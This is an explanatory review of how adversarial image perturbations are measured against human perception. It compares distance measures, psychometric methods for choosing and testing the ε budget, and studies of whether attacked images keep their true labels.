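In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) had 18 people compare 12 ImageNet photographs with 360 attacked versions, made using six attacks at five strengths. Participants rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". After a curve fit, the correlation with the average ratings was 0.517 for ℓ∞, 0.914 for ℓ2 and 0.936 for SSIM. Of the 15 image-quality measures, Most Apparent Distortion had the highest correlation, 0.977.

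Fezza and colleagues conclude that ℓp norms are unsuitable, but their data support a more favorable view of ℓ2. Its rank correlation, which considers only the order of the pictures, is 0.958. That is higher than SSIM's 0.939, and only Most Apparent Distortion does better. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, another of the measures, is a logarithmic version of ℓ2 for pictures of one size, and its rank correlation is also 0.958. However, all six attacks add a pattern to the pixel values, so the study did not include the shifts and rotations on which ℓ2 fails.

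Sen and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a distance matches perception only if all just-noticeably changed versions of a picture are equally far from the original. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and ten kinds of change. Eight were simple patterns that moved chosen values towards the middle of the brightness range, and two came from attacks on the network Inception V3. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen each change until they could just see it, and could recheck the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

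The distances at which people first noticed a change varied widely. The table gives medians, with pixel values on the 0–255 scale.

| Distance | Picture | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | Panda | One-step attack: 1,068,581 | 96 random pixels: 8,928 |
| ℓ2 | Macaw | Many-step attack: about 1,049 | Every pixel: about 4,402 |
| ℓ∞ | Cat | 8 × 12 rectangle: 35 | 101 × 101 square: 12 |
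| ℓ2 between network features | Macaw | 288 random red values: 1.8 | Many-step attack: 13.6 |

Another comparison rules out every ℓp norm. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same size in any such norm. On the cat image, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 62 steps when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 steps when they were around the eyes. On the panda image, they noticed a change to red alone in 288 pixels at 57.5 steps, but a change to all three colours in 96 pixels at 31 steps.

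A change to a central square of the panda picture became visible at a median of 6 steps, compared with 9.5 for a change to the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border made the change easier to see.

SSIM also failed the test, as did the earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness values must move to turn one picture's histogram into the other's. The ℓ3 norm, which lies between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, varied least. That ranking is weaker evidence than the failures, because it depends on the researchers' choice to put the measures on a common scale by dividing each one's spread by the original picture's distance from an all-black one.

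Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with a different task. Participants saw a photograph and an attacked version for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The attacks included ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, slight warping, recolouring, changes to the JPEG encoding, and two new attacks that search within an LPIPS limit. When the two pictures were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

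For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet and slightly lower with ResNet-50. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than ℓ2.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

Sen and colleagues rejected a network-based distance and Laidlaw and colleagues found one that works well, but the two distances differ. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, while LPIPS combines several layers and keeps track of position. Sen and colleagues also computed their two attacks against Inception V3 itself. An attack on a network is likely to disturb its late features, so large feature distances are to be expected for those attacks.

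The experiments also test different properties of a distance. Sen and colleagues asked whether one threshold fits every kind of change to a picture. A correlation of 0.94 between group averages shows that attacks with a larger average LPIPS tend to be more visible, which can be true even if no single threshold exists. The data from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that none does. With the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of the changes made by one of the new attacks and 27% of those made by the other. Part of this gap may arise because an attack need not reach the limit. Running the arrow-key experiment with LPIPS would settle whether a single threshold exists. Until then, the evidence supports using LPIPS to compare the visibility of different attacks, but not as a cut-off for single pictures.

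### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which small changes can mislead. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) tested similarity measures using a reference picture and two distorted versions of it. An attack imperceptibly altered the version that the measure rated closer to the reference until the measure rated the other one closer. Every measure tested was vulnerable, and warped pictures made to mislead LPIPS also misled other measures.

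Such errors can distort a stability score in either direction. If an invisible change produces a large LPIPS distance, the limit excludes it and the model may look more stable than it is. An attack that searches within the limit can also exploit visible changes that produce a small distance, which may make the model look less stable than it is.

One precaution is to compute the distance with a separate, fixed network, because using the classifier under test gives each model a different set of allowed perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one ImageNet classifier using each kind of distance. They doubled the limit for AlexNet to allow for its larger distances. The classifier's accuracy was 53.8% when the distance came from its own features and 2.4% when it came from AlexNet's. However, a separate network such as AlexNet can be misled too.

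The two LPIPS-based attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested with observers did not simply find changes that were obvious to people but small in LPIPS. Even for the more visible of the two, at a limit of 0.5, participants judged 73% of the pairs to be the same, compared with 58% for recolouring at its middle strength.

Pixel norms have a similar weakness. Sharif and colleagues made their misleading CIFAR-10 pictures by holding the norm fixed and searching for pictures with low SSIM. Such a search is possible with any distance that departs from perception, so this weakness doesn't justify returning to norms. A distance that correlates well with people's judgments on other pictures may not do so on the pictures an attack produces, which is a reason to show those pictures to people.

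### Why a smaller distance does not prove invisibility

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a set of 216,000 altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images. At ℓ∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255, the average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, and the average SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. They decline to call even the 8/255 pictures imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows low measured distortion, not that people cannot see the change. They are right, since inferring invisibility would require a threshold measured with observers for the same version of LPIPS and similar viewing conditions. Even with such a threshold, a low average would not show that the change was invisible in every picture, because the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 was 0.07, nearly as large as the average.

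Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show that the changes allowed by a single norm can differ widely. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all changes. With a budget of 20 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can push 20 values from black to full brightness or change 1,275 values by 4/255 each. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget fixed and also capped the change to any one value.

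On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, while the median LPIPS fell by about 68%. The cap did more than reduce the total change. When Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack with the same ℓ1 size for each picture, its median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 under the cap. Results varied more on models trained to resist attacks, and for some of them the same attack's success rate fell too far under any cap. Like Eddoubi and colleagues, Shirian and colleagues do not claim that the lower LPIPS makes the changes invisible.

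An evaluator can use such a cap to rule out glaring spots, but must apply it during the search. In a CIFAR-10 test with a cap of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 92% of pictures when it searched within the cap, but on 47% when the researchers clipped the perturbations afterward. Adding the cap does not solve the problem of shifts and rotations because, as Sharif and colleagues observe, a second limit cannot readmit a harmless-looking change that the first wrongly excludes. Accepting pictures that meet either limit would instead let in anything that one of them wrongly admits.

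### What speaks for each distance

An ℓp norm is the best choice for comparison with published scores, and it defines a set of perturbations that can be reproduced exactly. An ℓ∞ limit converts directly into brightness steps and works the same way at every image size. ℓ2 agrees much better with people's ratings of added noise than ℓ∞ does, provided the images are all the same size.

SSIM suits an evaluator who wants to allow for texture without depending on a trained network. With a just-noticeable-difference map, an attack can clip the change at each pixel to that pixel's threshold as easily as to an ℓ∞ budget. A colour distance is useful when the attacker may recolour the picture, since a large but even shift in colour can look natural.

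The case for LPIPS is strongest when one limit has to cover several kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks within an LPIPS limit and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. It correctly classified 32.5% of the pictures under all five of the other attack types, none of which was used in its training, compared with 12.3% for a model trained on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. But searching for attacks within an LPIPS limit is harder, and a poor search can make a model look more stable than it is. Each step of one of the LPIPS attacks requires an approximate solution to a large system of equations, and bringing a picture back within the limit takes another approximation.

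No formula has yet replaced human observers for establishing that people will not notice a change. Observers can even help search for adversarial examples. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar used people's judgements of similarity in place of a norm and found adversarial examples within a few rounds. That is too laborious for a large test set. It is more practical to define the perturbation set with a norm, report a perceptual distance for the pictures the attack produces, and test a sample of those pictures on people.

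## Setting the bound and testing it on people

After choosing a distance measure, evaluators must set a perturbation budget, and most copy one from earlier papers. Studies that tested the most popular budget, 8/255, on human observers report detection rates from 27% to over 80%, though much of that range comes from differences in how the studies asked the question.

### Where the usual budgets came from

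The ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 became standard through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples. Neither number came from an experiment on perception.

The MNIST budget deliberately allows visible changes. A change of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone can see on a black background. The budget is justified on the grounds that the digits stay legible. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a shift of 0.3 leaves the dark ones darker than mid-grey and the bright ones brighter. This argument fails at 0.5, because an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square.

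A budget of 8/255 is harder to justify, because it matches neither the precision of an image file nor a measured threshold. All four budgets are conventions, and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the ImageNet budget of 4/255 spread in much the same way, from one training paper to the next and then into the RobustBench rankings.

Only the lower end of the range of budgets has a physical basis. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) left budgets below 1/255 out of their study of human observers because a screen cannot display changes that small.

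Researchers often use the same budget for very different pictures. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained with 8/255 on both 32 × 32 CIFAR pictures and 224 × 224 photographs of birds. Budgets vary more in other fields. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, work on perturbations that people can add to their photographs so that an image generator cannot learn their faces. Earlier methods for this used budgets of 32/255, about 25.5/255 and 4/255. Xu and colleagues chose the smallest because larger changes tend to be easy to see, and then tested it on observers.

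People who build attacks have a reason to prefer a large budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on commercial models that describe pictures. In the paper's comparison of budgets, the attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time at 16/255, 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255. The main experiments use 16/255.

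Medical images are a good case for a smaller budget. A CT scan may have 4,096 brightness levels, and to see soft tissue, a radiologist spreads a narrow band of them across the screen's full brightness range. A budget of 8/255 of the scan's full range lets each value change by about 128 levels. In a band 400 levels wide, that is almost a third of the screen's brightness range. Zhao and colleagues still kept their budget unchanged when they attacked chest X-rays. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes medical images as important but less frequently tested, so an evaluator in this area has little established practice to follow and more reason to measure what people notice.

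### Measuring a detection threshold

In a single-image task, participants see one picture at a time and say whether it has been altered. In a side-by-side task, they see the original and the altered version together, which makes small differences easier to find. In a forced-choice task, they must pick the altered picture even when they see no difference, so guessing is correct 50% of the time.

The share of altered pictures that participants flag, the hit rate, means little by itself. Someone who calls every picture altered has a hit rate of 100%. The study also has to include clean pictures and count how often participants flag those, which is the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

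d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A hit rate of 80% with 20% false alarms therefore gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. The same hit rate with 60% false alarms gives 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6. Participants in the second case flag just as many altered pictures but are much worse at telling them from clean ones. A d′ of zero means participants cannot tell altered pictures from clean ones.

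Forced choice mostly avoids the problem, because participants cannot choose how readily to say "altered". Under the usual assumptions, the share correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 0.6 corresponds to 66% correct, and 1.7 to 88%. Researchers can use these conversions to compare studies that used different tasks.

To find a threshold, the researcher repeats the task at several budgets and plots the share correct against ε. The result is a psychometric curve, usually fitted as

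P(ε) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × S(ε),

where γ is the share correct by guessing, λ is the share of careless errors, and S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In forced choice, γ is 0.5, and the usual threshold is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfection. Suppose participants are right 52% of the time at 1/255, 58% at 2/255, 76% at 4/255 and 95% at 8/255. The threshold, or just noticeable difference, is then slightly below 4/255.

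A staircase procedure finds the threshold with fewer trials. The program weakens the change after three correct answers in a row and strengthens it after any mistake. The strength settles where a person has a 50% chance of getting three in a row right, which corresponds to 79% correct answers, since 0.794³ is about 0.5.

The arrow-key method that Sen and colleagues used is quicker still, but each participant decides what counts as "just visible", so the result again depends on how willing they are to report a change. Whatever the method, observers notice a change at the threshold fairly often (at 75% correct, d′ is 0.95). The budget has to be set below the threshold if changes are meant to go unnoticed.

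### Four studies that tested 8/255

| Study | Participants and pictures | Task | Result at 8/255 | Clean-image errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 people; birds, 224 × 224 | Single pictures, altered or not | Over 80% flagged | Plotted, no figure stated |
| Xu and colleagues | 26 people; high-resolution faces | Pairs: first, second or "the same" | 60.8% correct | No clean pairs described |
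| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups; photographs from a 2017 attack competition | Single pictures, altered or not | 27.4% flagged | 6.9% flagged |
| Shah and colleagues | 36 people; photographs of people | Pairs, original on the left, three-level rating | 48% chance of a visible difference, from a fitted model | No clean pairs described |

Only Zhao and colleagues report both rates needed to calculate d′. Their participants flagged 27.4% of the altered pictures and 6.9% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. With the same sensitivity, participants in a forced-choice test would answer correctly about 73% and 90% of the time, respectively. These figures are rough because they use averages over all participants and assume normal curves of equal width.

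Zhao and colleagues point out that participants judged 58% of the 16/255 pictures to be clean even though they were looking for changes. This mostly reflects caution, since the participants could tell changed pictures from clean ones well and hardly ever flagged a clean one. With the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 52% of the 8/255 pictures instead of 27% if they had been willing to flag 20% of the clean ones.

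Redgrave and Czajka show the false-alarm rate only in a graph, but they report that participants almost always missed the smallest changes, which were 1/255. Participants presumably flagged clean pictures no more often than these, so the false-alarm rate was probably well under 60%. If it was 20% or less, d′ at 8/255 was at least 1.7. Participants also flagged a majority of the pictures at 4/255.

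The result from Xu and colleagues is harder to convert to d′ because participants could also answer "the same", which was always wrong since every pair contained an altered picture. If all the mistakes at 8/255 were "same" answers, and those participants would have split evenly between the two pictures if forced to choose, the share correct would rise from 60.8% to 80.4%. If none were, it would stay at 60.8%. So d′ lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The same calculation for 16/255, where participants were right 88.3% of the time, gives 1.7 to 2.2. The values from Zhao and colleagues, 0.9 and 1.9, fall within these two ranges respectively, so the studies may agree.

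At 4/255, participants were right 35% of the time. Xu and colleagues consider this chance level for three possible answers and conclude that the pictures were indistinguishable. But people who see no difference may not spread their answers evenly. Someone who saw nothing and answered "the same" every time would score zero. The 35% could consist of lucky guesses, or participants could have spotted the altered picture in up to 35% of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. Xu and colleagues also cite a negative Z-score of −0.39, but their Z-scores closely match what the normal curve gives for the share of correct answers. On that scale, zero means 50% correct, so a negative score doesn't show that participants couldn't see the change.

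Shah and colleagues had participants rate each difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2), or perceptible and annoying (3). They fitted a normal curve to the ratings and reported a 17% chance of a perceptible difference at 4/255, 48% at 8/255 and 78% at 16/255. These figures probably understate what people saw, because they match a cut-off of 2 on the curve, and a rating of 2 already means "perceptible". The published averages and probabilities imply that about two-thirds of the ratings at 8/255 were 2 or 3, compared with roughly one in eight at 1/255. The study also did not guard against people reporting a difference because they expected one, since the altered picture was always on the right.

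The studies do not support calling a change of 8/255 imperceptible, because in each of them people who looked for the change found it in a good share of the pictures. The evidence on 4/255 is mixed, and 1/255 is close to invisible. Changes that small can still expose a weakness. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, they caused ordinarily trained bird classifiers to get almost every picture wrong.

### Why detection rates differ at the same budget

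How noticeable a change is depends heavily on its pattern. Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all at 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures altered by AnyAttack, 54% of those altered by SSA-CWA, 30% for M-Attack and 32% for M-Attack-V2. These percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because participants had to pick half of the pictures and the four figures therefore had to average 50%. Participants were told that exactly half of the pictures were altered, when all of them were.

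Part of the difference is that some attacks don't use their whole budget. At 16/255, the average change per value was about 15 steps for SSA-CWA but 10 for M-Attack-V2. Size doesn't explain all of it, because AnyAttack made slightly smaller changes than SSA-CWA, about 14 steps, and participants picked its pictures far more often. M-Attack-V2 perturbs pictures to fool several image encoders at once, while Redgrave and Czajka attacked a single ResNet50 or DenseNet121, so their pictures may have carried a more visible pattern at the same ε.

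Instructions and the mix of pictures also affect how readily people say "altered". Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean picture beside one altered by 8/255, which taught them what to look for. Four-fifths of the pictures that followed were altered, compared with half in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Someone who senses that most pictures are altered has good reason to say "altered" when in doubt.

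Redgrave and Czajka's participants could also compare a picture with their memory of another version, because each set of 50 pictures contained ten birds in five versions each, one clean and four altered. Xu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues showed the original on the screen, which should make detection even easier. Their rates were nevertheless lower than Redgrave and Czajka's, which suggests that the pattern of the alteration, the subject of the picture or participants' willingness to flag pictures had a larger effect than the comparison. The subject could matter because birds are often photographed against sky or a blurred background, which does little to mask changes.

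Resolution affects how visible the noise is because it changes the size of the picture on the screen. At 96 pixels per inch, a CIFAR-10 picture shown at its original size is about 8.5 millimetres wide. Seen from 57 centimetres, one degree of vision covers 38 pixels, so the finest noise has 19 light–dark cycles per degree. The eye is most sensitive to contrast at roughly two to five cycles per degree. Enlarging the picture eight times lowers the finest noise to 2.4 cycles per degree, which people see much better. A detection rate for CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be interpreted without the display size. None of the four studies tested people on CIFAR-10 pictures, so they do not show directly how visible a change of 8/255 is on the pictures where researchers use that bound most.

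### SCOOTER, a standard protocol

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol and software for running such a study online. It is designed for unrestricted attacks, which have no ε and may, for instance, recolour a wall or redraw part of a picture with an image generator. Most of it also applies to bounded changes.

Participants must first pass a five-picture colour-vision test without a mistake. They then see six pairs of pictures and must identify the edited one in at least five. In the main part, each participant rates 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". The software draws the pictures at random, so a participant does not necessarily see both versions of a picture. Six attention checks are mixed in, and anyone who fails two or more is excluded.

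SCOOTER tests for equivalence, which requires evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by less than 0.2 points in either direction. It runs one test against each limit, and the altered pictures count as imperceptible only if both succeed. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, looks for a difference, and a small or careless study can easily miss one that exists. The tests use a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some participants giving higher ratings than others and some pictures receiving them.

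Fazlija and colleagues applied this to six attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed. Even the least visible attack, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real pictures in the same experiment. Real pictures from the same collection averaged 1.03 in the test of another attack, NCF. People doubt clean pictures more when the altered ones are subtle, so a false-alarm rate from one study cannot replace one missing from another.

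Automated scores could not replace the participants' judgments. Standard measures of image quality ranked NCF first, but people found its pictures the least convincing. When asked to rate the same pictures, GPT-4o recognised 96% of the real ones but only 29% of those altered by AdvPP.

A SCOOTER study needs about 50 usable participants and costs around £215. In the first experiment, only 74 of 128 people finished without failing a check. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, even though the recruitment service, Prolific, had already screened out people who reported colour blindness. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of them were not paying attention, because many participants never chose the answer "I don't see a digit".

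An evaluator who adapts the protocol to a fixed ε should change the practice pictures and find a new justification for the margin of 0.2. The practice pictures contain obvious edits, such as odd colours and prominent noise, so they don't prepare participants to look for a faint pattern. Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on how much the average rating of real pictures varied between random groups of 50 participants. That variation shows how small a difference a study of this size can detect, but not which differences are too small to matter.

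### Viewing conditions and the meaning of "unnoticed"

Participants in the SCOOTER experiments spent an average of 5.9 to 8.4 seconds on each picture, and took longest over the two attacks whose pictures they found hardest to judge. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second. People may notice a change in eight seconds that they would miss in one. Online studies also leave the choice of screen, brightness and viewing distance to the participant. SCOOTER excludes phones and tablets but cannot standardise monitors. If the survey page shrinks or recompresses a picture, it may remove some of the noise before participants see it.

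Viewers find small changes much more easily when they can zoom in or switch back and forth between two versions in the same place. Expertise may also help. Radiologists know what a normal scan looks like and can adjust its contrast, and people who work on adversarial examples know what the noise looks like. Untrained volunteers are the right participants for a claim about the general public, but not about either of these groups.

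"Unnoticed" can mean that people would not notice the change if they had no reason to look for it, or that they could not detect it on inspection. All four studies at 8/255 asked people to look, so they provide little evidence about the first meaning, and casual viewers would probably notice less. Redgrave and Czajka argue that large perturbations are less dangerous because a human operator could spot them. But their participants had just seen examples and had nothing else to do, while an operator may be watching for something else.

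To test the first claim, a researcher can give participants an unrelated task, such as naming the bird, and then ask whether anything looked odd. Each person can be surprised only once, so this test needs many more participants.

The right test depends on the use. Someone protecting a family photograph has the original and cares how the copy looks, so a side-by-side test fits. A moderator checking uploads has no original, so a single-image test is more suitable. The argument behind the feature test does not strictly depend on changes being undetectable, because people can see faint noise and still ignore it. Undetectability is still the safer standard, because a change that people cannot find under careful inspection will also escape a casual glance, but not necessarily the reverse. A paper that describes its perturbations as "imperceptible" makes this stronger claim and should include a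 test of it.

### A procedure for choosing ε

1. **State the claim.** Say who the observers are, whether they know that some pictures are altered, whether they have the original, and how long they may look.

2. **Prepare the pictures.** Draw them from the evaluation's own test set, including some with smooth backgrounds, and attack them at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Use the attacks and models that the evaluation will use. If the claim covers the whole perturbation set, add simple patterns that are easy to see, such as a faint square or broad stripes. The budget permits these as well, including the central square that Sen and colleagues tested.

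3. **Control the display.** Save the pictures without lossy compression, fix their size on the screen, and record the size, viewing distance and time limit.

4. **Run a forced-choice test for a claim about inspection.** Put the altered picture on a random side and leave out the "same" answer. Include practice trials and a few obvious changes to catch inattention. If the claim concerns pictures seen without their originals, use single images, make half of them clean, and report both hits and false alarms.

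5. **Set a ceiling before collecting data.** One reasonable ceiling is 60% correct, a d′ of about 0.36. Choose the largest budget at which the upper confidence limit stays below the ceiling for every type of pattern. With 400 independent judgements and 54% correct, the one-sided 95% limit is about 58%, so that budget would pass. Several answers from the same person or about the same picture are not independent, so a real study needs more than this calculation suggests. Check the keenest observers and the most revealing pictures separately, since an average can hide them.

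6. **Test the final adversarial examples on new participants.** A different attack or model may produce a more visible pattern at the same ε. If the pictures fail, lower the budget and run the attack again within it.

7. **Keep the customary budget as a second result.** Report the score at 8/255 beside the score at the tested budget, and attach the claim about human perception only to the latter.

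## Checking that the correct answer has not changed

Robust accuracy compares the model's answers with the original labels, so it is a fair measure only if every permitted picture still deserves its label. This is a weaker condition than requiring that people not notice the change. People often spot a change of 16/255 when they look for it, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made few errors when naming single pictures altered by that much. Evaluators therefore need to test separately how large a change must be for people to notice it and how large it must be for them to call the object something else.

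If the input change alters the correct label, the stability score can be too low or too high, because the test penalizes a model for switching to the new correct answer and rewards it for keeping the old one, which is now wrong.

### When the model ignores a real change

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study invariance errors, where a model's prediction stays the same although the true label has changed. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly stable model still classifies it as a 3.

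They write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign x to a different class. It is the human counterpart of the model's minimum distortion, Δ(x). If the model classifies x correctly and Δ(x) is larger than ε*(x), the model must make an invariance error, because it still gives the original answer for a perturbed picture that people assign to a different class.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for alterations to MNIST test digits that stayed within the limit on the size of the change but made people see a different digit. They wrote a program that searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration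 counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the digit the same new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Altered by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Even at 0.3, the customary MNIST budget, about a quarter of the digits can become other digits. At 0.4, people relabelled 88% of the digits altered by hand, so a model that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12%. One published model came with a correct proof that its robust accuracy at 0.4 was at least 87%, but robust accuracy here means agreement with the original labels. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label for 96% and people's label for 63%.

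Training with a larger budget ε can make this worse. Robust training penalises a model for changing its answer anywhere within the budget, so if the budget exceeds ε*(x), the model learns the wrong label for some pictures. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the relabelled digits fell as the budget grew. For the digits relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained at 0.3 agreed 0% of the time. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on alterations of 0.3 or more.

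The standard test set does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and few lie between two classes. A model can therefore rely on shortcuts such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to pick out the 8s in MNIST and remains useful under changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

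Choosing a better ε does not fully solve the problem, because a norm does not rank changes as people do. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible, so a budget large enough to test whether the model withstands this noise also requires it to ignore the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance which always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

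### Invalid images at 8/255

The MNIST budgets are large, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for changed labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model had 366 million weights and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered pictures. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a record at the time.

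Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the model had got wrong. They chose from the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, as if the attack had turned the object into one of another class. The others showed no clear object.

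On average, the three people were right about 64% of the 2,629 pictures. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 pictures that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the model's score without the invalid pictures, which raised it from 73.71% to 79.49%. But an attack returns only one altered version of each original. If that version is invalid, another permitted version may still fool the model and keep its label. The score therefore depends on how the evaluator treats the 727 originals:

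| Treatment of the 727 originals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Left out | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| All count as successes | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

The first row is right if all these originals also have a valid altered version that the model gets wrong, and the last row is right if none of them do. Leaving these originals out means assuming that the model would do as well on them as on the rest.

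The human figure of 90.46% has several weaknesses. It comes from three researchers who know CIFAR-10 well, which is a small and unusual sample. The perturbations were designed to fool the network rather than the judges, so the figure is not a human robust accuracy, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody checked the other 7,371 pictures.

The people also labelled the clean versions of the 2,629 pictures. They scored about 25 points higher on these but still mislabelled more than one in ten, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But the validity rule is lenient. If a picture looks equally like a dog and a horse, and each of the four judges picks one of the two at random, at least two will choose the original label 69% of the time, and the picture will count as valid.

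### The limit predicted by the scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger models and more data could raise robust accuracy. From a large set of training runs, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The loss here measures the model's error on clean and attacked test pictures combined. For synthetic training pictures as good as real ones, it is

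loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and a loss of 0.48 remains. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or 89.8%.

This is close to the human estimate of 90.46%, and Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the limit to invalid pictures. The match is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because another formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts to 86.8%. The prediction also extends far beyond the data, since they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model used. Finally, the scaling law describes future models under attacks designed for them, while the human estimate comes from pictures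 designed to fool one existing model. The invalid pictures are good evidence that a model with human judgement would score below 100%, but they don't establish that the limit is 90%.

### Perturbations that sway people

Because robust training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, an attack on a robust network is more likely to change features that people use.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 online participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations computed on a robust network stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations aimed at a particular category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations computed on an ordinary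 network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

These perturbations are large. On a 224 × 224 picture, an ℓ2 length of 30 is about 20 brightness steps per value, or five times the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255. Even a 10% chance of steering people to the chosen category required a length of about 9. The experiment therefore does not show that perturbations within the usual ImageNet budget often change labels, though it does suggest that invalid images will become more common as models become more robust.

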